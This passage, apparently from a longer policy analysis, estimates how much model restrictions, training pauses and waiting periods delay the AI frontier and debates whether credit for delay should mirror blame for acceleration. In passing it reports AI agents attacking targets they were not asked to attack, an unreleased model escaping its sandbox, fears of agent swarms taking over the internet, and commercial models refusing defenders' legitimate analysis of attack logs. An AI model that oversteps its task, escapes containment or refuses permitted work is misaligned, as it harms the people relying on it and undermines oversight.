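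The third row is included because GPT-5.5 also had restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave vetted defenders of critical infrastructure a more permissive version. A defender that Anthropic had not given access to Mythos might have had to wait for that version.

The four-month estimate is very uncertain, as Epoch's ranges show. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both only three months ahead of trend, OpenAI had caught up by late April. If Mythos Preview was 13 months ahead and GPT-5.5 was one month ahead, the delay was a year.

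Epoch's index also mostly measures how well models exploit flaws, which is a different skill from finding them. Reports of serious flaws at 21 major organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools. The restriction may therefore have caused little delay in finding flaws for anyone who could afford to run older models at scale.

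### Who finds a substitute first

Commey shows how the restriction could delay defenders more than attackers, the opposite of what was intended. An intelligence service or a rich criminal group that can't use a withheld model may steal it, distil it, buy access through a middleman or wait for a foreign equivalent. A small organisation defending itself usually has fewer of these options.

In the model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ, so its chance of finding one next week does not depend on how long it has already looked. The probability that it still has none after *s* years is e^(−λs), and its average wait is 1/λ. Commey sets λ at 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If a group has several independent ways to get a substitute, λ is the sum of their rates.

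These assumptions also give the expected delay from a temporary hold. If a developer withholds a model for a time *t*, each group waits until it finds a substitute or the hold ends, whichever comes first. The average wait is the probability that the group is still waiting, added up over every moment of the hold:

expected delay = ∫₀ᵗ e^(−λs) ds = (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

This is the rival bound with an uncertain lead. For sophisticated attackers and a two-month hold, λ*t* is 0.95 × 2/12, or 0.158. The expected delay is (1 − 0.854) / 0.95 = 0.154 years, or about 1.85 months. The hold delays these attackers by almost the full two months because they have only a 15% chance of finding a substitute in that time.

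| Length of hold | Sophisticated attackers (λ = 0.95) | Defenders (λ = 0.70) | People with no substitute (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.85 months | 1.89 months | 2 months |
| 12 months | 7.7 months | 8.6 months | 12 months |
| Permanent | 12.6 months | 17.1 months | no access |

Commey's worry hardly applies to a two-month hold, which delays defenders only about a day longer than sophisticated attackers. It matters much more for long holds. After a year of restriction, 61% of sophisticated attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of defenders. A permanent hold delays defenders four and a half months longer than sophisticated attackers.

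Withholding a finished model can still be better than releasing it. Amateur attackers are unlikely to find a substitute, so a hold delays them for its full length. Release would give them the model immediately, and nobody can recall a downloadable model. In Commey's main example, the best policy is to give selected defenders a long head start before publishing the model. In a test of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release of a downloadable model with safeguards came out best in 44% and a head start in 31%. These shares depend heavily on the range of assumptions tested, so they are weak evidence of which policy is usually right.

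Project Glasswing gave selected defenders a head start of this kind. It helps only if they protect their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public. If defenders finish at a rate μ, the chance that they manage this within a window *t* is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)*t*))

The chance is about 32% for a two-month window and 60% for a six-month window, using Commey's μ of 2.5 a year (an average of almost five months). The six-month window fits the case of Anthropic's partners better, because Fable 5 blocks requests about hacking and they therefore kept their advantage over Anthropic's ordinary customers after June.

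Filters of this kind can also delay defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commey says that Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse records of the attack with leading commercial models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff completed the analysis with a copy of GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused, so the incident isn't evidence about Fable 5 in particular.

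All of Commey's rates are illustrative rather than estimated from data, and he doesn't claim to know how quickly real attackers find substitutes. Measured lags offer a rough check. He cites AISI's July 2026 finding that the best downloadable models performed about as well in hacking tests as closed models from four to seven months earlier. If attackers could get a substitute after five and a half months on average, a two-month hold would still delay them by 1.7 months, but a permanent hold would delay them by only five and a half months instead of 12.6. The estimate for a short hold is therefore fairly reliable even if the rates are wrong, unlike the estimate for a long one.

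Real substitutes also don't arrive at a constant rate. They become more likely as rivals approach the same level, and they often reach everyone at once. GPT-5.5 became available to attackers and defenders in the same week, whereas Commey assumes that each group finds its substitute independently. Under his rate for sophisticated attackers, the chance of a substitute within 16 days was about 4%. Either that rate is too low here, or GPT-5.5 was not an adequate substitute for the April version. GPT-5.5 seems to have been a partial substitute, which Commey's model can't represent.

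Commey compares restricting a model with releasing one that people can download. Anthropic would have offered Mythos Preview through its own servers, where it can monitor users and block them, so a general release in April would have helped attackers less than a downloadable model would.

### Caution or cost

Anthropic may have restricted Mythos Preview partly for commercial reasons. If the model needed a lot of computing power to run, Anthropic may not have had enough chips to offer it to everyone, and safety would have been a more flattering reason to give. The system card says the decision was "largely due to" the model's hacking abilities, which allows for other reasons.

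Prices give this claim some support. Once their free credits ran out, Glasswing partners would pay $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50. The general release therefore came with a 60% price cut, which may mean the new model was much cheaper to run. Even then, Anthropic expected to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks unless it had enough capacity. The company was evidently short of computing power in June, and the shortage may have been worse in April.

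But shortage alone would not normally lead a company to restrict a product this way. Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to anyone at the high price and limited how much each customer used. Instead, it gave away up to $100 million of use, enough for 800 billion tokens of output at the listed price. It also allowed only cybersecurity work, although other work would not necessarily have cost more to serve. It kept the hacking ability restricted after June, when the model had become cheaper, so high costs can't explain that restriction. In the month before the June launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards.

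Caution is therefore the better explanation for the hacking restriction, and the estimate of about four months still holds. For the general abilities, caution and cost both fit the evidence. Anthropic might have released them sooner if it had finished its filters earlier or had more chips.

The estimated delay depends on when Anthropic could first have served the public. If it had enough chips for a general release in April, its decision delayed the general abilities by up to two months, whether it acted from caution or to save money. If it could not have served the public before June, its caution caused no delay. If it could have started in May, caution accounts for about a month.

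The motive for withholding a model does not by itself change these numbers. If Anthropic had been able to release the model in April and had held it back only to save money, the public would have waited just as long. Whether the company would deserve less credit for the delay in that case is a moral question.

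## Pauses and agreed slowdowns

By early December 2026, the heads of four leading AI developers had publicly backed a slower pace, but only OpenAI and Anthropic were known to have postponed any training. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks will probably delay the world frontier by one to three weeks. A joint pause would delay it longer, though developers would recover some of the lost time.

### The letter of 2023

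In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers didn't quickly agree to one.

No leading developer announced a pause. Google said in May that its Gemini model was still in training, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. OpenAI came closest to complying, apparently without intending to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. OpenAI might therefore have been able to agree to the pause without changing its plans, in which case the agreement would not have delayed its work.

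In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He says the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. On his argument, a pause is more useful now because researchers would spend the extra months with models that misbehave in ways worth studying, rather than with GPT-4.

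### The calls of September 2026

The idea returned in 2026 with support from AI companies. In June Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI argued that no single company should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Axios reported that OpenAI then helped word the July petition by AI company employees.

In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets they had not been asked to attack. This alarmed him, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

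Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
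3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

He uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, and he did not propose to halt training.

Musk replied within an hour that "Dario is right". According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators. None of the three named a date or a number of months.

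ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked his proposals for global agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible, shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, quickly objected that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their calls were an election ploy or a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).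 Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

The critics have a point about incentives, because a slowdown that binds everyone tends to preserve the leader's lead. Sacks's dare was a reasonable test of sincerity, since a delay that binds only the leader tends to shrink that lead.

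The White House preferred self-regulation. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with Trump that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only a start.

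### What the companies did

OpenAI had stopped some training before Amodei's essay appeared. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. 凤凰网's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026) quotes a 30 November essay in which OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training and evaluation of its strongest models in September to improve safety and security, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The two accounts may describe the same pause. In both, OpenAI stopped to fix its own safety problems, so neither is good evidence that the September endorsements changed its plans.

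On 30 November, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the models better against theft and improve their alignment. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security, after moving dozens in earlier months. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on future ones.

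Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and some launches have already been delayed. Like the restriction on Mythos Preview, this pause withholds releases and doesn't by itself slow development.

Google and SpaceXAI do not appear to have postponed anything. Constantin notes that, the day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Altman has mostly offered proposals. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, he described to employees three proposals that the industry had discussed. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that on 30 November he called for limits on how smart AI can get relative to people. The limits would rise as safety measures and human abilities improve.

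Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors may have thought the delay would cost the company little, or that it would help its reputation. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, and such a breakthrough could also have raised the share price.

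### How much of a pause lasts

A developer that pauses for six months does not necessarily end up six months behind. Chips keep arriving and researchers keep having ideas, so it may progress faster than usual when it resumes. If it recovers a share *c* of the lost time, then:

lasting delay from a joint pause = *p*(1 − *c*)

lasting delay from a lone pause = the smaller of *p*(1 − *c*) and *l*

As before, *p* is the length of the pause and *l* is the lead over the next developer who does not pause. The second line adds recovery to the rival bound and assumes that the rival keeps to its schedule.

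With *p* = 6 and *c* = 0.5, a joint pause delays the frontier by three months. If a leader two months ahead pauses alone, the frontier is delayed by two months, and the leader ends up one month behind its rival.

| Share recovered (*c*) | Joint six-month pause | Lone six-month pause, two-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 2 months |
| 0.5 | 3 months | 2 months |
| 0.8 | 1.2 months | 1.2 months |

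These figures apply to capabilities that arrive after developers have finished catching up. A capability due in the first week of a joint pause could still arrive almost six months late, even if developers later made up most of the lost time.

The earlier estimates of how fast effective compute grows give a rough value for *c*. Suppose computing power normally multiplies by *h* each year and better methods multiply its effect by *a*. During the pause, chips accumulate as usual but research on methods continues at only a fraction *f* of its normal pace. When the pause ends, the developer has this share of the progress it would otherwise have made:

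*c* = (ln *h* + *f* ln *a*) / (ln *h* + ln *a*)

| Research that continues (*f*) | *c* if *h* = 4, *a* = 3 | *c* if *h* = 2.5, *a* = 3 | Lasting delay from a joint six-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.45 | 2.7 to 3.3 months |
| Half | 0.78 | 0.73 | 1.3 to 1.6 months |
| All | 1 | 1 | 0 months |

So *c* = 0.5 roughly describes a strict pause in which all research on better methods stops but chips keep arriving. A ban on large training runs alone would leave *f* much higher and cause little lasting delay. The formula probably overstates recovery because it assumes developers can immediately use all the chips and ideas that accumulated during the pause. In practice, a training run takes months, and researchers learn from each large run how to do the next.

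OpenAI's sudden progress in pretraining in 2026 gives some support to a high *c*, if gw is right that it came from two years of accumulated research. A pause could end in the same kind of jump. But OpenAI kept building reasoning models and bought many more chips during those two years, so its recovery is much better evidence about a bottleneck in one part of development than about a halt to all of it.

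Developers could also prepare for the end of a pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a rule requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. It warns that companies might produce training data in advance and that human researchers would keep finding more efficient ways to run models. It therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Revenue from customers would also pay for more chips, which would raise *c* further.

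The best argument for a low *c* is that AI now does some of the research. If a pause leaves researchers with older models, they lose a new model's capabilities and its help in building the next one. A long pause might also persuade investors to fund fewer data centres, so chips would not accumulate as planned. Both effects should grow with the length of the pause, so the share recovered is probably higher after a six-week pause than after a year-long one.

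### Anthropic's delay in weeks

With *c* = 0.5, Anthropic's six-week delay sets the company back three weeks, but it may set the frontier back by less. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart. In November the gap was much smaller. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, and by the 17th Epoch AI had found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra about level with it. If their next models are equally close, OpenAI will reach the next level about a week after Anthropic would have without the delay, and the frontier will slip by about a week. If OpenAI is already ahead internally, Anthropic's delay won't set the frontier back at all.

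The transfer of staff could matter more than the six weeks. Nolan reports that the dozens who moved earlier will work on safety indefinitely, so Anthropic's research may stay slower after January.

The 14-day wait causes only a short delay per model. If a new model makes research 25% faster than the old one did, 14 days with the old model produce as much as 11.2 days with the new one, so Anthropic loses 2.8 days. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for a significantly more powerful model, which would delay research by 12 to 18 days on the same assumption. AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use only models that finished training about nine months earlier. That rule would cause a much longer delay, because several generations of models now appear within nine months. Unlike a single pause, a waiting period also delays research again with every new model.

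### How long a joint pause could last

Amodei accepts that China limits how far American companies can slow down together. If they slow down by more than their lead, he writes, Chinese projects that don't slow down will pull ahead. According to ABC News, he says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

This limit is hard to reconcile with his case for slowing down. He believes an extra "year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but American companies acting without China could gain at most 6 to 12 months before losing their lead. They would gain the extra year or two only if China also slowed down, either under an agreement or because it had less to copy.

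Recovery doesn't relax the limit as much as the formula might suggest. Suppose the lead is six months and American developers pause for a year with *c* = 0.5. Their lasting delay is six months, so they end up roughly level with China. But Chinese developers would catch up halfway through the pause and then be ahead for months before the Americans drew level again. If even a temporary Chinese lead is dangerous, the pause itself has to be shorter than the lead.

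An American pause would also slow Chinese companies, as AI Futures Project points out, because they would have less to distil or steal. If a six-month American pause delayed Chinese companies by two months, the Americans could pause for eight months before losing a six-month lead. Nobody has measured this effect well, and it would shrink if Chinese companies became more self-sufficient.

A slowdown can achieve the same delay as a pause while letting work continue. A year at half speed loses six months of progress, the same as a six-month halt. AI Futures Project proposes that a company reserve 70% of its computing power for customers, 25% for safety research whose results and code it has to publish, and 5% for private research. If the company used the 25% for capabilities research instead, it would be giving the results to its competitors. This kind of plan is harder to enforce than a complete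 halt because auditors have to check what each chip is doing.

### Antitrust law

The formula gives developers a reason to pause together, but doing so could violate American competition law. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is a classic example. A safety motive may not protect developers. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

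Six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The case looks weak on the public record, because courts generally want evidence of an actual agreement, and competitors who praise the same essay have not necessarily agreed to do anything. The case would look stronger if the companies then postponed their models by similar amounts, so the suit may discourage the coordination that a joint pause requires.

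Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman said that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption before working on safety. Both could be right, because a company can test its models or postpone training without consulting anyone, but promising a rival that it will do so could violate antitrust law. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption and welcomed guidance from regulators.

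A law would avoid the problem. Companies that obey a legal limit on the pace of AI development haven't conspired, and American law generally protects companies that lobby for such a limit, even if it would also hurt their competitors. This may be one reason Amodei (2026) outlined legislation for Congress in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

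### Whether progress slowed after September

The autumn's measurements show no sign of a slowdown. On 20 November METR reported that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index, five points above the previous record. At the long-run pace of 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes more than four months.

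We can't tell from these results whether the September calls had any effect, because developers had probably begun training the models released in November before the calls. Anthropic's postponed run wasn't due to begin until November, so the postponement can't affect the results until well into 2027, when the model from that run would have been released.

Two months is also too short a period to detect even a large change. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by 47% in two months. If progress suddenly fell to half that speed, they would grow by 21%, leaving the best model's horizon about 18% shorter than expected. METR's measurements are too imprecise to detect that difference. Its 95% interval for GPT-5 in 2025 ran from about one hour to four and a half hours. After a year at half speed, horizons would have grown about threefold instead of tenfold, which researchers should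 be able to detect.

A single six-week delay would be almost impossible to detect this way even in 2027, because it would leave the time horizon only about 25% shorter than it would otherwise have been on the same date, well within the error for one model. Training records, which embedded evaluators can inspect, would be much better evidence. Progress has also been speeding up, so a slowdown could succeed and AI could still advance as fast as it did in 2025. By METR's estimate, Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled in a year, so it now makes about as much progress in six weeks as it made in three months a year ago.

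### A pause on cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. While testing unreleased models, each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

The companies' joint statement of 5 December announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

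Here too, a pause can delay a discovery only until the nearest rival makes it. Two companies made such discoveries separately within a short time, so a third may not be far behind. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser similarly argues against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic pause when a foreign developer is three months from finding the same weaknesses, they delay discovery elsewhere by three months at most, and possibly not at all.

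The companies would probably recover almost all the lost progress after the pause. They would keep improving their general models during it, and a better model could quickly find what its predecessor would have found months earlier. But a lasting delay matters less in this case, because the pause would serve its purpose if it held until defenders had replaced vulnerable systems, even if every postponed discovery arrived the following week.

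## Whether credit for delay should mirror blame for acceleration

Estimates of delay and acceleration should use the same rule, so that a developer can't assume one counterfactual when it speeds AI up and another when it slows AI down. Credit and blame are less symmetrical. A month of delay may do as much good as a month of acceleration does harm, but the people who caused the delay may deserve little praise for it, and they deserve none if slowing AI down makes things worse.

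### One rule for both directions

Suppose a lab speeds up and releases a model in January instead of July. Critics say it brought AI forward by six months. The lab replies that its nearest rival would have released an equally good model in March, so it brought the capability forward by only two months. A year later, the lab finishes another model, again two months ahead of its nearest rival. It holds the model back for six months and announces that it has delayed AI by six months. By the reasoning it used to answer its critics, it delayed the capability by only two months.

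The lab applied the rival bound to its blame and forgot it when claiming credit. A hostile critic could make the opposite mistake.

| Account | Acceleration | Delay | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's | 2 months | 6 months | 4 months of delay |
| A hostile critic's | 6 months | 2 months | 4 months of acceleration |
| Rival counted both times | 2 months | 2 months | None |
| Rival ignored both times | 6 months | 6 months | None |

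It is correct to count the rival in both cases, because it existed in both. But the results can differ. If the rival had fallen five months behind by the second year, the lab would have accelerated AI by two months and delayed it by five. To claim the longer delay, the lab would need evidence that the gap had grown.

A lab that isn't sure how far behind its rivals are should use the same odds for delay and acceleration. If it thinks the nearest rival is equally likely to be two months behind or more than six, a six-month change in its schedule moves the frontier by four months on average (half of 2 plus half of 6), whether the lab slows down or speeds up.

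Credit and blame also have to be measured against the same baseline. A company might measure its delays against its own plans and its accelerations against the industry's trend. If it doubles its pace and then postpones one model by a month, it is a month behind its plan and still far ahead of the trend. Calling the postponement a delay and the doubling normal progress would hide the company's overall acceleration.

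It is harder to hold credit and blame to the same standard of evidence, because a lab can easily prove when it finished a model it withheld, while outsiders can only guess what its rivals would have released. If a lab's claim about its rivals is accepted as a reason to blame it less for acceleration, critics can use the same claim to give it less credit for delay.

Amodei writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", which assumes that others would carry on. He also writes that slowing down could gain an extra year or two. These claims are compatible, because the first is about one company staying out and the second is about companies slowing down together. But blame then also has to be judged against what the companies could do together. If the leading companies could delay AI by a year by all slowing down,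 their racing brings it forward by a year.

Each company can still truthfully say that the others would have gone ahead without it. Suppose two labs are a day apart and everyone else is a year behind them. Removing either lab would delay the frontier by a day at most, but removing both would delay it by a year. The Shapley division assigns each lab about half a year of acceleration. If both held back for a year, it would also credit each with about half a year of delay, although neither alone could have delayed the frontier by more than a day.

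### The consequentialist case for symmetry

According to the symmetry thesis, a month of delay deserves as much credit as a month of acceleration deserves blame, other things equal. The simplest argument for it comes from consequentialism, the view that only the outcomes of an action make it right or wrong. If the world is worse by some amount when a dangerous capability arrives in May instead of June, then delaying it until June makes the world better by the same amount.

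That argument applies when the month gained and the month lost are the same, but different months can have different values. Suppose a capability is due in June, and the risk of a catastrophe is 11% if it arrives in May, 10% if it arrives in June and 9.5% if it arrives in July. A lab that brings it forward to May adds one percentage point of risk, while a lab that pushes it back to July removes half a point. The acceleration does twice as much harm as the delay does good. A consequentialist who thinks extra preparation time has diminishing returns should therefore expect acceleration to be somewhat worse than an equal delay is good.

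Consequentialists also have a reason to separate praise from outcomes. Praising someone has its own consequences, so on their view people should give a delay whatever amount of praise does the most good, which may be more or less than the delay was worth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* contrasts several accounts of what justifies praise and blame, including a broadly Kantian one on which they respond to a person's free choice. Someone who accepts that account will care less about how many months the delay lasted and more about why the developer waited.

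### Doing harm and allowing it

Many philosophers believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Pushing a stranger into a river is worse than failing to pull one out, even if both strangers drown. If they are right, bringing a dangerous model forward by a month is worse than passing up a chance to delay it by a month.

James Rachels challenged the distinction between killing and letting die in 1975 with a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but finds that his cousin has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that the distinction doesn't matter in itself. Its defenders can answer that both men's motives are so terrible that they hide a difference which would show up in other cases.

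Even if people have a weaker duty to prevent harm than to avoid causing it, delay doesn't clearly earn less credit. People who prevent harm without a strong duty to do so, such as rescuers, normally earn more praise. Whether delay is like rescue depends on who causes it. A lab that holds back its own model is like someone who refrains from causing harm. A government that slows down other people's models is more like a rescuer, except that it also burdens people who wanted the chips for harmless purposes.

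The distinction is also hard to apply to dates. A developer that advances the frontier seldom harms anyone directly, but it enables users, rivals or the model itself to do harm sooner. I think this gives some reason to blame a company more for racing than for failing to slow others down, but hardly any reason to give it less credit when it does slow them down.

### How much restraint a developer owes

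The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* attributes to the philosopher Andrew Eshleman the view that minor wrongs can earn blame, but minimally decent behaviour doesn't seem to be enough for praise. For example, people would blame a driver for running a red light but wouldn't praise one for stopping. If it would be wrong to release a model before it is safe, a developer that waits has only done its duty.

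A defender of symmetry can accept this and move the zero point:

credit = months of delay − months owed

Suppose a developer owes the public three months of testing. If it waits three months, it earns no credit; if it waits five, it earns credit for two; and if it waits only one, it deserves blame for two. Credit and blame still mirror each other, but both are measured from the three months it owed, rather than from the earliest date it could have released the model.

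Someone then has to decide how many months of delay a developer owes. Anthropic's own safety policy didn't require it to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, so by that standard the whole restriction went beyond its duty. But a company can't reduce what it owes other people by writing itself a lenient policy. Society hasn't agreed on a standard either, so any developer can describe ordinary testing as a sacrifice.

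The size of the sacrifice also matters. A driver who stops at a red light loses a few seconds, while a company that accepts a long delay could lose its lead and billions of dollars. People do praise those who make a large sacrifice to do their duty, such as an employee who reports a crime and expects to lose her job. So the objection is strong against claiming credit for routine tests, including much of the time OpenAI spent preparing GPT-4, but much weaker against claiming credit for a long delay that hurts the company.

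### Could they have done otherwise?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susan Wolf and Dana Nelkin have questioned the common assumption that praise and blame require the same abilities. Blaming someone seems unfair if she was unable to do the right thing. But a woman who stops for an injured child seems no less praiseworthy if her kindness made her unable to walk past.

In AI, this asymmetry favours developers. Executives often say that competition gives them no choice but to race. If they are right, it would be unfair to blame them for racing, but an executive who held back because conscience made racing unthinkable would still deserve praise. Blame would then be harder to earn than praise, whereas Eshleman's point implies that blame is easier to earn.

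The excuse is usually weak, because a company can slow down even if it would lose money or first place. Anthropic, for example, postponed a training run in November 2026 when OpenAI's best released model was about level with its own. Wolf and Nelkin's point also concerns whether a person is responsible at all, not whether a responsible person should get more blame for a month of acceleration than credit for a month of delay.

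A delay ordered by a government is different. When Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026, it was obeying the law, so any credit or blame for the interruption belongs mainly to the officials who gave the order. People who carry out an order may have good reasons of their own, but their compliance is poor evidence of those reasons.

### Knobe's chairman

People judge good and bad side effects very differently. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about the chairman of a company. In one version of the story, the chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants profit, and the programme goes ahead and harms it. The other version is the same except that the programme helps the environment.

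Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read about the help said he had *not* helped it intentionally. Knobe then tried a military story on 42 other people, in which a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill moves his soldiers into or out of the line of fire. The results were similar, at 77% and 70%. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful agents an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 out of 6 for praise.

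The result has held up well in most Western samples. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* lists two successful replications, one with a somewhat larger effect than the original. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) gave the chairman story to 2,295 randomly chosen people in Germany. They found that 90.5% called the harm intentional, while 7.5% called the help intentional. On a scale from 1 to 6, blame averaged 5.18 and praise 2.44.

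In the German data, judgements about intention may explain roughly half of the difference between blame and praise for the chairman. Among people who thought he had acted intentionally, blame for the harm averaged 5.3 and praise for the help 3.9, a gap of 1.4 points, which is about half as large as in the whole sample. The estimate is rough, since only 86 people thought that he had helped on purpose, and they may have differed from the others in other ways.

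Most people who call the harm intentional seem to mean it, rather than saying so only to condemn the chairman. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, asked 67 people to rank four statements, two of which blamed him. About 52% put first the statement that he had harmed the environment intentionally and deserved blame. Only 21% preferred the one that blamed him but denied that he had acted intentionally, although it would also have let them condemn him.

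Outside the West the pattern is less reliable. *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures* (Robbins, Shepard and Rochat, 2017) found it in several places, including South Korea and the United States. In Samoa it reversed, and people were more likely to call the help intentional than the harm. Results in Vanuatu leaned the same way but were less clear. Follow-up experiments suggested that the reason might be the status of the decision-maker, who was a village high chief in both countries.

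These experiments show how people assign credit, not how they should. A defender of symmetry can call the asymmetry a bias, and the results from Samoa make it harder to defend that asymmetry as a universal moral truth. A better reply is that the symmetry thesis requires cases that differ only in outcome, and Knobe's differ in another way. The chairman doesn't care about the environment in either story, but his indifference is much more obviously a fault when he is about to do damage. We can learn from these cases what people think of an agent who delays AI by accident, but little about one who delays it on purpose and at some sacrifice.

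### Whether motive matters

American chip controls fall between those two. Washington meant to slow Chinese AI, but its aim was to keep a national advantage. If slower Chinese development also gives the world more time to make AI safe, that benefit is closer to a side effect. The controls may also have slightly sped up progress at the world frontier. Officials who claim credit for the unintended benefit also have to accept responsibility for any unintended acceleration.

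Companies have mixed motives too. Karpf notes that Anthropic was boasting of a possible $30 trillion market when Amodei called for a slower pace. Withholding a model can save scarce chips as well as prevent misuse.

One way to separate mixed motives is to ask whether the agent would have done the same thing without the selfish reason. Caution alone would probably have led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it would also have led Anthropic to restrict the model's general abilities.

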